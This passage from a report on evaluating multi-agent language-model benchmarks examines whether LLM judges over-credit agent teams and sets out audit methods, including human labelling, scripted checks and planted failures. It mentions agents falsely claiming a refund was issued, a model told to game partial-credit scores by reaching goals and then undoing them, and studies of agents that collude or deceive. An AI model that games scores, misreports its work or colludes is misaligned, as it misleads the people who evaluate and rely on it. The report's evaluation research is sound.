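| Coding | GPT-4o mini, 65.1 (66.3) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 76.2 (55.5) | −1.0 |
| Research | GPT-4o mini, 84.1 (52.0) | Llama 3.3 70B, 72.0 (80.0) | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o mini, 33.6 (61.5) | Llama 3.1 70B, 75.0 (0.21) | −0.5 |
| Database | Llama 3.1 70B, 53.0 (37.7) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 60.9 (45.0) | −0.1 |
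| Bargaining | GPT-4o mini, 74.5 (74.2) | GPT-4o mini, 74.2 (74.5) | 0.3 |
| Werewolf | Llama 3.3 70B, 36.3 (76.3) | Llama 3.3 70B, 76.3 (36.3) | 0.9 |

The caption to the original results calls the coordination score "a good indicator" of the task score because, in three scenarios, the model with the highest coordination score supposedly also has the highest task score. The table shows this in only two scenarios, Bargaining and Werewolf. Even if the two scores were unrelated, one would expect about 1.2 such matches in six scenarios with five models.

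The correlations are also weak evidence in the other direction. With five models, a perfect match or perfect reversal occurs by chance in one of every 60 scenarios on average, so the chance of at least one in six scenarios is about 10%. The coding result, the only perfect reversal, may also compare two sets of a language model's judgments. If the reversal is real, this may be because a strong model can write most of the program by itself, which leaves the judge little teamwork to rate.

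The database task scores provide almost no information about the models. There are five possible causes and the agents may name two, so a team that guessed at random would be right 40% of the time. On the 50 test cases, such a team would usually score between 26% and 54%. All five models scored within this range, from 28.5% to 53%. The differences between them may be pure chance, so even a perfect measure of coordination could not be expected to correlate with them.

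That leaves Minecraft and Werewolf as the two scenarios with rule-based results that clearly separate at least some of the models, and they support opposite conclusions. In Werewolf, coordination scores put the teams in the same order as win rates but give little idea of how far apart they were. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo have nearly the same coordination score (76.3 and 75.9), although Llama won 35% of its full games and GPT-3.5 only 9%.

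Rank correlations can't establish over-credit. A judge that added 20 points to every team's rating would over-credit all of them without changing their order. A judge could also get the average score right and still rank the teams badly.

### Good coordination with a bad result

In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score, 75.00, but a task score of 0.21. The gap of about 75 points can't all be read as over-credit, because the two scales have different minimums. A coordination score of 75 corresponds to an average rating of 3.75, and agents that talk and plan get at least 20, however badly they do it. The task score is the share of blocks placed correctly, which can be zero.

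Zhu and colleagues also found a reason for the failure that has little to do with teamwork. Agents act in Minecraft by calling functions, for example to place a block. Fewer than half of Llama 3.1 70B's calls could be executed, compared with about 80% for the other two Llama models and nearly 100% for the two GPT models. Its agents may have divided the work sensibly and told each other what they needed, but failed because their commands were malformed. Without this model, the rank correlation in Minecraft is zero, so most of the apparent conflict between the two scores comes from one team with a technical problem.

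However, this defence does not fully explain the 75. The communication judge is supposed to consider whether the agents used the results of their work to guide their decisions. A team whose commands keep failing should notice, tell its members and try something else. A team that did this may have earned its rating, but if it kept planning as though the blocks were in place, the rating was too high by the benchmark's own criteria. The published averages don't show which happened.

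Zhu and colleagues' appendix includes an example of poor communication in Minecraft. One agent could not fetch smooth sandstone, and another suggested looking in a chest. They then told each other several times, in almost the same words, to go to the chest. In later rounds, two agents took turns offering to help design auxiliary blocks, again without adding anything. Zhu and colleagues don't give the judge's rating for this exchange. A high rating would have been direct evidence of over-credit.

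TeamBench shows why a task's outcome is a poor measure of coordination. When Kim and colleagues put the agents in containers, reviewers tried to edit code far less often, but cases in which the Executor took over planning rose from 261 to 416. The pass rate did not measurably change, so a script that checked only the final work would have missed both changes. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks report how often agents step outside their roles, as well as how often teams pass. These results make it difficult to use the pass rate alone as the reference standard for a coordination score.

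Their alternative is to measure what coordination achieves. The Teamwork Necessity Index compares a team with two single agents, one that sees the full requirements and one that sees only the short brief:

index = (team score − restricted score) / (full-access score − restricted score)

If the agent with full access scores 0.9, the restricted agent 0.4 and the team 0.7, the index is 0.6, so the team recovered 60% of the score lost to the missing requirements. Kim and colleagues summarise the index only for tasks where the gap between the two single agents exceeds 0.05, because dividing by a tiny gap would make the index unstable.

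The index relies on scripts, so a lenient judge can't inflate it, but it doesn't show how the team closed the gap. An Executor that guessed the missing requirements would get the same credit as one that received them from the Planner. A judge that reads the messages could in principle tell the two apart, which is a good reason to keep judge ratings if they can be made reliable.

### Human ratings of the same teams

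Zhu and colleagues compared the coordination judge's scores with human ratings in one scenario, Werewolf. Six annotators familiar with natural language processing research rated 60 tasks, two per task, using the same instructions and material as the judge. The next table shows their average ratings alongside the villagers' win rates in full games.

| Villagers' model | Win rate | Communication, people | Communication, judge | Planning, people | Planning, judge |
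|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |

On average, the judge rated communication 0.02 points lower than people did and planning 0.04 points higher. Its rating was higher than theirs in four of the ten comparisons and lower in six. This is the most direct evidence on whether the benchmark's coordination score over-credits teams, and it shows no general leniency.

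The judge and the human raters agreed less closely on individual models than the paper suggests. The text gives the largest gap in communication scores as 0.38 points, but the paper's table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini, which the judge scored lower than people did. People also rated GPT-4o mini's communication almost a full point above Llama 3.1 8B's, while the judge gave both 3.00.

The judge, GPT-4o, rated the planning of the two models that won most often higher than people did, and that of the other three slightly lower. Its ratings range from 3.00 to 3.89, and the human ratings from 3.06 to 3.44. GPT-4o read the game logs, so it may have rated teams' planning higher because they did well. That would help explain why the coordination score follows the win rate so closely in this game. With only five models, the pattern could also be chance.

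Werewolf is a favourable setting for such a check because communication is most of the game. Villagers win by sharing what they know and voting together, and the environment passes on every message. The result may not carry over to Minecraft or coding, where a judge must also tell whether the agents' actions worked. People who read the same records as the judge can make the same mistakes. If an agent falsely reports success and nothing in the record contradicts it, both may rate the team too highly.

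People don't always agree on what good communication is, either. The appendix presents a conversation between two research agents about tensor decomposition, a mathematical method for simplifying large data sets, as an example of good communication with "insightful views". Elsewhere, it describes what is evidently the same conversation as excessively repetitive and lacking progress. This is probably an editing mistake, but an evaluator using these examples to train human raters would not know which description to follow.

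### What would show over-credit

For the KPI, an evaluator could draw a random sample of runs and have a script or trained people decide which milestones each team reached. This would give the detector's false acceptance rate. With 100 unreached milestones from unrelated runs and a rate near 20%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The over-credit would be the difference between the original KPI and the KPI recalculated from the correct milestones. The sample should also show how often the detector credits the wrong agents, since this changes the score even if every milestone is right.

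The coordination score has to be checked against human ratings of the teams' conduct, collected in every scenario and not only in Werewolf. The sample needs many teams that failed, because a lenient judge would probably overrate them. Raters should record their ratings before they learn the result. If the judge's average is clearly higher than theirs, the judge over-credits the teams.

An evaluator could test whether the judge is rating coordination by changing a team's reported result from failure to success while keeping its messages the same. If the communication rating rises, the judge is giving credit for the outcome. The evaluator could also keep the result and replace useful messages with empty offers of help, like those in the Minecraft example. If the rating stays the same, the judge is giving credit for the appearance of teamwork.

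### Reports scored by judges, a script and people

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, scored the same teams with five language-model judges and a script to test whether a team does better if its manager can send work back. Each team had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager, and wrote a business report about a gaming laptop from its product page and customer reviews. The Manager could order up to two revisions in the hierarchical version of the team, but could only comment in the flat version. Both versions used the same models in the same roles and wrote about the same 43 laptops, producing 86 reports in total.

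The judges rated the finished reports, not the agents' conversations, and slightly preferred the flat teams. On a scale from 1 to 5, the flat teams averaged 4.72 for Utility (practical advice, analysis of causes and strategic depth) and the hierarchical teams averaged 4.62 (p = 0.009). The flat teams also scored higher for Writing Clarity, but that result depended more on which judges were included.

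The script checked the laptops' technical details and found no difference between the flat and hierarchical teams. Its first version gave them 4.52 and 4.54 out of 5, respectively, but Agachan and colleagues found errors in the script, which sometimes mistook graphics memory for the computer's main memory, for example. A repaired version showed that 85 of the 86 reports gave every detail correctly. If an evaluator had checked a judge's accuracy scores against the first script, the judge's correct approvals would have looked like over-credit.

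Agachan and colleagues then had two people compare the teams' reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team had written which. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices (54%). One rater chose the flat team 14 times out of 20 and the other seven times out of 19. The comparison is too small to show that the judges were wrong, but it does not confirm their preference either.

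The judges may have reacted to hedging. Another script found 5.03 hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words in hierarchical reports, compared with 3.30 in flat reports. The two kinds of team hedged about equally in their first drafts, but when the Manager asked for changes, the Writer usually kept most of the draft and added qualifications. The judges marked the hierarchical reports down for conciseness, even though both kinds were about the same length. It is less clear whether the added hedging made the reports worse, since a hedge can also express real uncertainty.

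The study does not test whether LLM judges over-credit teams, because the judges and the script measured different qualities. A report can have all its specifications right and still give poor strategic advice. To check the judges against the script, Agachan and colleagues would have had to ask the judges about the specifications too. Even then, the judges would have had almost no failing work to accept, because only one of the 86 reports contained an error. A better test would use tasks on which teams often fail, and have the judge and the script check the same quality.

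All five judges gave the flat teams a higher average for Utility, but they disagreed about how good the work was. GPT-5.4's average rating was 3.86, while the other four averaged between 4.44 and 4.68. Switching from GPT-5.4 to any of the other judges would raise the average score for the same work by more than half a point, about six times the difference between the two kinds of team. Using the same judges for both kinds of team removes this effect from the comparison, but it does not show which judge's scoring level is right.

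### Later use of the metrics

Developers are still building on these metrics. MASEval's *MultiAgentBench*, an undated documentation page, describes a version of the benchmark that works with other agent software. It keeps the language-model scoring and uses a copy of the original code with some bugs fixed. According to the page, this version is in beta and its developers have not yet validated its results against the original. They have also not tested the Minecraft scenario, where the original coordination and task scores differed most.

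The way the software records messages can also affect the scores. MASEval calculates a communication score only if the agents' messages are in a log of a particular format. Its own connector to the original benchmark's agents creates this log, but developers who connect other agents must provide it themselves. If they don't, the communication score is missing even if the agents exchanged hundreds of messages. In the original definition, a team that exchanges no messages gets 0, so an evaluator who replaced a missing score with 0 would under-credit the team because of a logging fault.

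## Which checks keep a team's score honest?

Evaluators should use scripts to check the finished work wherever possible, because this keeps a judge's errors out of the score. For the remaining work, they should have people label a random sample of the judged runs and test the judge on work with known faults. In the invented benchmark below, 272 human labels show that a judged success rate of 40% should have been about 22.5%.

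The benchmark has 100 tasks in which teams of agents run the office of an online shop. In 60 tasks, the team changes data or code, for example by refunding an order. In the other 40, it writes either a reply to a complaint (20 tasks) or a monthly sales report (20 tasks). Two teams, X and Y, built on different models, attempt every task ten times. This gives 1,200 runs that a script can grade and 800 that need a judge.

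### Scripted milestones

After a refund task, a script reads the shop's database. It checks that there is exactly one refund, for the right order and amount, that the stock count is correct, and that the customer's inbox contains a confirmation. A language model could instead read the transcript and mark these conditions as met. If an agent wrote "refund issued" after its command had failed, the model might mark the refund as complete, but the script would find no refund.

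Some milestones leave nothing in the final state to check. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests agents on hacking exercises, where one milestone may be identifying which service a computer runs. Its evaluator labels such milestones from the record of the run. An evaluator doing this can require evidence from a tool's output, not just the agent's own words. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets the judge abstain when the saved record lacks enough evidence. Without that option, a judge may guess in the agent's favor. Shi and colleagues gave a judge the text of a financial memo without its charts, and it marked the chart items correct while stating that it could not verify them.

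*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) checks the final state of each desktop task against an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Language model judgments account for only 11.53% of the total score, and at most half for any one task. Before release, two people solved each task independently, and the developers looked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. In one example, a user wants the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would pass.

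Scripts can also measure some of what a team achieves by communicating. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits the necessary information among the agents. In one task, five agents with private calendars must find a meeting time, and a script checks whether everyone is free. The benchmark also counts the tokens (pieces of text) in the agents' messages and reports the score per 1,000 tokens. That ratio can hide large differences in success. With DeepSeek-v3.2 on the simpler calendars, one set-up succeeded 45% of the time and another 74%, but their scores per 1,000 tokens were almost the same (88.8 and 88.1).

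In the shop benchmark, the evaluator first confirms that each script accepts a known solution and rejects both an untouched shop and a damaged solution. Team X passes 318 of its 600 scripted runs (53%) and Team Y passes 270 (45%).

### How partial credit can mislead

A scoring system that records milestones as they happen may still give a team credit for a refund that was for the wrong amount and that the team later cancelled and never replaced.

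In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured how much manipulation can raise a run's score when the final result is the same. They paired ordinary runs with runs that ended with the same goals met but came from a model instructed to look for ways to raise the score, such as reaching a goal temporarily and then undoing it. They found matching pairs for 15 of 18 tasks. A rule that credits the best state reached gave the manipulated runs 0.252 more on a scale from 0 to 1. Two language-model judges gave them 0.022 and 0.017 more, rising to 0.069 and 0.048 when the attacker targeted each judge directly. A rule that scores only the final state gives both runs in a pair the same score by definition. The attacks were deliberate, so the study doesn't show how often teams produce such runs on their own.

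A check of the final state can miss harm the agent did earlier. For example, an agent could email one customer's address to another and then delete the message from its outbox. The evaluator therefore also needs a log of forbidden actions.

Partial credit can also reward a team for doing nothing. If four of a refund task's ten checks confirm that other orders are unchanged, they pass before the team starts, and an idle team scores 40%. *ProCredit* (2026) avoids this by counting only checks that fail at the start. The four that pass at the start are still useful as safeguards, so the shop's script gives no points for them but fails any run that makes one fail.

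Several checks may also reward the same fact. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the same figures earned credit in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. An agent can also collect points by listing every possible answer. Kim and colleagues discourage this with scripts that mark most of the checks as failed when it happens.

Even when checkpoints are sound, scoring agents by checkpoints can rank them differently from counting finished tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, when both models can take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% versus 48.9%) but completes fewer tasks (13.0% versus 18.2%). TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a software firm, limited this problem by giving an unfinished task at most half credit. By contrast, *The Agent's First Day* (2026) averages the share of checkpoints that agents complete. An evaluator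 who publishes such an average should also report the share of finished tasks.

### The audit sample

The judge approves 320 of the 800 written submissions, rejects 460 and returns no verdict on 20. The raw success rate is therefore 40%.

The evaluator wants to know how many approvals are wrong, so people label a larger share of approvals than of rejections. They label a random 160 of the 320 approvals and 92 of the 460 rejections, spread evenly over teams and task types, plus all 20 runs without a verdict. Two experts grade each submission independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the team's name, and a third settles disagreements. Hiding the verdict matters because the models in TeamBench's audit mostly copied the verdict they saw.

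| Judge's verdict | Runs | Labelled | Good | Failing | Each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 320 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 2 runs |
| Fail | 460 | 92 | 4 | 88 | 5 runs |
| Missing | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 run |

The judge approved 80 of the 168 failing submissions in the sample that have a verdict, or 48%. This overstates the false acceptance rate because the sample overrepresents approved work. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies each count by the number of runs each label represents, which is 2 for approved work and 5 for rejected work. This gives 80 × 2 = 160 wrongly approved submissions and 88 × 5 = 440 rightly rejected ones, for a false acceptance rate of 160/600, or 27%.

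Likewise, the number of good submissions is 80 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 180, so the true success rate is about 22.5%, with a margin of error of about four points. An evaluator who simply averaged the labels from a plain random sample would need about 440 of them for the same margin. Oversampling approvals helps because half of them are wrong, which makes their labels hard to predict, while nearly all rejections are right.

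An audit can measure false acceptance only if it samples runs that were marked as passed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because either the grader rejected good work or the task was broken. They note that their sample contains no passes, so it can't show how often the benchmarks accept failing work.

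To save labour, they first had two language models label all 150 runs. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. The other 46 labels came from the models alone. This is a sensible use of limited time, but two lenient models can agree on the same false acceptance. An evaluator looking for false acceptances should therefore have people review a large sample of the cases on which the models agree, and weight that sample to match those cases' share of all runs, as with the shop's rejections.

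### How many failing items?

Sometimes an evaluator already has a set of failing items, for instance from a script, and wants to know what share the judge approves. To estimate a false acceptance rate f within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of failing items needed is

n = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / d²

The number is highest when f is 50%, at 97 for a margin of ten points and 385 for a margin of five.

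If 10% of the work fails, a plain random sample needs about 970 labels to include 97 failing items. With 168 failing items, the shop's audit had a margin of error of about three points, smaller than the formula gives, because the evaluator also knew exactly how many runs the judge had approved and rejected.

The formula treats the items as independent. If several come from the same task, the evaluator has to multiply the number it gives by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, the factor that widened TeamBench's interval, where m is now the number of failing items per task. The next table uses an illustrative ρ of 0.1 and an f of 50%.

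| Source of the failing items | Needed for a margin of 10 points | Needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| A different task for each item | 97 | 385 |
| 100 tasks | 97 | about 560 |
| 40 tasks | about 115 | about 8,700 |

With 40 tasks, the evaluator practically can't reach the five-point margin by running the same tasks again, because further runs barely narrow the margin. The evaluator needs more tasks. This limit applies only to claims about how the judge would do on new tasks of the same kind. A random sample of the shop's 800 runs can describe those runs without any allowance for the number of tasks.

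### Reporting every combination

The evaluator next reports the weighted results for each team and task type.

| Team and task type (200 runs each) | Good, approved | Failing, approved | Good, rejected | Failing, rejected | No verdict | Judged success | Audited success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, replies | 60 | 28 | 5 | 105 | 2 | 44% | 32.5% |
| X, reports | 32 | 48 | 5 | 110 | 5 | 40% | 18.5% |
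| Y, replies | 48 | 34 | 5 | 110 | 3 | 41% | 26.5% |
| Y, reports | 20 | 50 | 5 | 115 | 10 | 35% | 12.5% |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 20 | 440 | 20 | 40% | 22.5% |

The judge's approval is a poor guide to whether a sales report is good. In the table, about 65% of the reports it approved are failing, compared with 36% of the replies it approved. This difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's false acceptance rates, meaning the share of failing work it approves, are much closer, at 30% for reports and 22% for replies. Most of the gap in wrong approvals arises because the teams write fewer good reports than good replies.

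Half of the missing verdicts are for Team Y's reports. All 20 submissions without a verdict were unfinished, so counting them as failures is correct in this case, but the evaluator learned this only by labelling them. Counting the missing verdicts as rejections lowers the false acceptance rate slightly, from 160/600 to 160/620.

Simple agreement would make the judge look better than it is. The judge agrees with the experts on 600 of the 780 runs with a verdict (77%), but a judge that rejected everything would agree just as often. Cohen's kappa is 0.49 for the real judge and 0 for one that always rejects. The experts' agreement with each other also belongs in the report. Before the third expert stepped in, the two labellers agreed on 245 of the 272 submissions (90%), for a kappa of about 0.77.

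Readers also need to know which items an agreement figure covers. Shi and colleagues report that their scripts agreed with their judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. That figure excludes the items the judge failed, and a script and a judge that miss the same errors would still agree.

Error rates from small groups of runs need intervals even when the auditors find no errors. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software. By their interval method, that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

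### What small audits can establish

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to look for collusion, in which some agents secretly pursue their own goals at the team's expense. The judge rated conversations from 0 to 5 on three questions. Three people checked the judge by rating 36 transcripts without knowing which experimental condition each came from.

The first column below gives the agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the other two columns, Nakamura and colleagues left out each person in turn and tested how closely the judge and the left-out person each reproduced the ranking of the transcripts from the remaining two people's ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is the same order). They then averaged the results.

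| Question | Agreement among people | Judge's match with two people | Third person's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents collude? | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did they try to tamper with other agents' decisions? | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did they try or plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The audit supports using the judge to rank conversations on the first question. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as another person did, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero on all three questions. That is weak evidence of equality on the second question, where the judge scored 0.42 and the third person 0.66, because a sizeable difference can go undetected with only 36 transcripts.

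The audit doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high, because it compares only rankings. The researchers also chose equal numbers of transcripts with low, medium and high judge scores, so the sample includes clear cases of collusion, which are easier to rank than the mix a judge would usually see. The result applies only to one judge model, GPT-5.4. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower collusion scores.

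Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, checked 40 of their judge's scores by hand. Their agent answers questions about Swiss companies, and the judge, GPT-5, scored its answers for correctness from 0 to 1. On 60 questions, the full system averaged 0.83, and the best system that searched registry notices without a map of the links between companies averaged 0.26.

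In the audit, the judge's scores differed from the manual labels by an average of 0.168, and five of the 40 were off by more than half a point. Even if the judge had overrated the full system by 0.168 and underrated its rival by the same amount, a lead of 0.23 would remain, so it is hard to attribute the whole lead to the judge. The audit gives much less support to the smaller lead of 0.12 over a version without the component that selects the agent's tools. The judge could have produced that lead by scoring one version slightly more leniently, and 40 labels are too few to measure its errors for each version separately.

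Capozzi and Helbing also left out labels marked as uncertain. The answers with those labels were probably the hardest to grade, so agreement on all answers may be lower. The researchers treat the scores as useful for comparing systems but not as "absolute ground truth".

Neither audit was large enough to measure a false acceptance rate precisely. If 20 of 40 audited items were failing and the judge approved 10 of those 20, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points.

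### Planted failures

Ordinary submissions may contain few examples of the fault that matters most, but the evaluator can create more by damaging copies of good work. For the shop, experts copy 40 good submissions and put one fault in each copy. They change the sales total in 20 reports and remove the required refund offer from 20 replies. They then mix the originals and the damaged copies in with ordinary submissions.

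| | Number | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| Original submissions | 40 | 36 |
| Reports with a wrong total | 20 | 15 |
| Replies without the refund offer | 20 | 7 |

The judge approves 22 of the 40 damaged submissions (55%), about twice its 27% rate for ordinary failing work. The 55% can't replace the audited rate, because a damaged copy has only one fault, while ordinary failures often have several. Testing the judge on the undamaged originals matters too, because otherwise a judge that rejected everything would appear to catch every fault.

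The evaluator can also use the planted failures to find what to repair. For example, a script can recalculate the sales total from the database. If this check catches 60 of the 98 failing reports the judge had approved and rejects no good ones, approvals drop from 320 to 260 and the judged success rate falls from 40% to 32.5%. The gap between the judged rate and the audited rate of 22.5% then shrinks from 17.5 points to 10.

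Another useful test is to deliberately undo a finished step and see whether the judge lowers its score. Yang and colleagues did this in 14 runs with two judges. One lowered its score in 10 runs and the other in 12. A rule that credited the best state each run reached never lowered the score.

Having a judge score exact copies of the same output tests whether it is consistent. Shi and colleagues gave their judge the same output three times and got scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. An evaluator who sees differences this large should average several verdicts per submission before comparing teams.

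### When to repeat the audit

A judge's error rates need to be measured again when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same. OSWorld 2.0's developers test each judge prompt on labelled examples of correct work and of incorrect work that looks deceptively similar, across the models they support. Their main experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark with qwen3.7-plus as both the agent and the judge. Since judge models determine only 11.53% of the total score, this change can move the average partial score by at most about 11.5 points, which would still be enough to change the order of two systems with similar scores.

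Changing the judge doesn't require new human labels if the work is the same. In the shop benchmark, the evaluator can run the new judge on the 272 labelled submissions and keep the original weights, because they depend on the sampling method. New teams or tasks require new labels because the work is different.

### Work that no script can grade

A script can check a reply for the right order number and a refund offer, but it can't determine whether an upset customer would find the reply considerate. For this kind of work, an audited judge score predicts what people would decide. The shop's evaluator can report that experts using this rubric would pass about 22.5% of the submissions, plus or minus four percentage points. The evaluator should also state who the experts were, include the rubric and show how often the experts disagreed. If the experts were shop managers, the score is weak evidence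 of what customers would think.

A more accurate judge won't solve the problem when experts barely agree with each other. In COLOSSEUM, people agreed least on whether agents had tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. A judge's average rating on such a question has no settled human standard behind it, however precise it looks. The evaluator can split the question into narrower ones, such as whether an agent made a claim that its own data contradicted, and check whether agreement improves.

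Labelling time depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If each expert needs 15 minutes per submission, two experts spend a combined 136 hours on the shop's 272 labels. Those labels are enough to show that the judge's 40% is far too high, but not to rank the teams. Team X leads on the written tasks by four points in the judge's scores and by six in the audit, but the margin of error on the audited lead is about eight points.

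Labelling all 800 submissions would take 400 hours and still leave a margin of error of about six points, because the teams' results also vary by chance from run to run. Halving that margin would take four times as many submissions, all with human labels. Team X already leads by eight points on the 60 scripted tasks, also with a margin of error of about six points, and those tasks needed no labels once the scripts had been checked. Both margins were calculated as if runs of the same task were independent, so the real ones are probably wider. If the evaluator mainly wants to know which team runs the shop better, the money would be better spent on more scripted tasks. If the evaluator wants to know which team writes better to customers, they have to pay for the labels or report that the audit found no clear winner.
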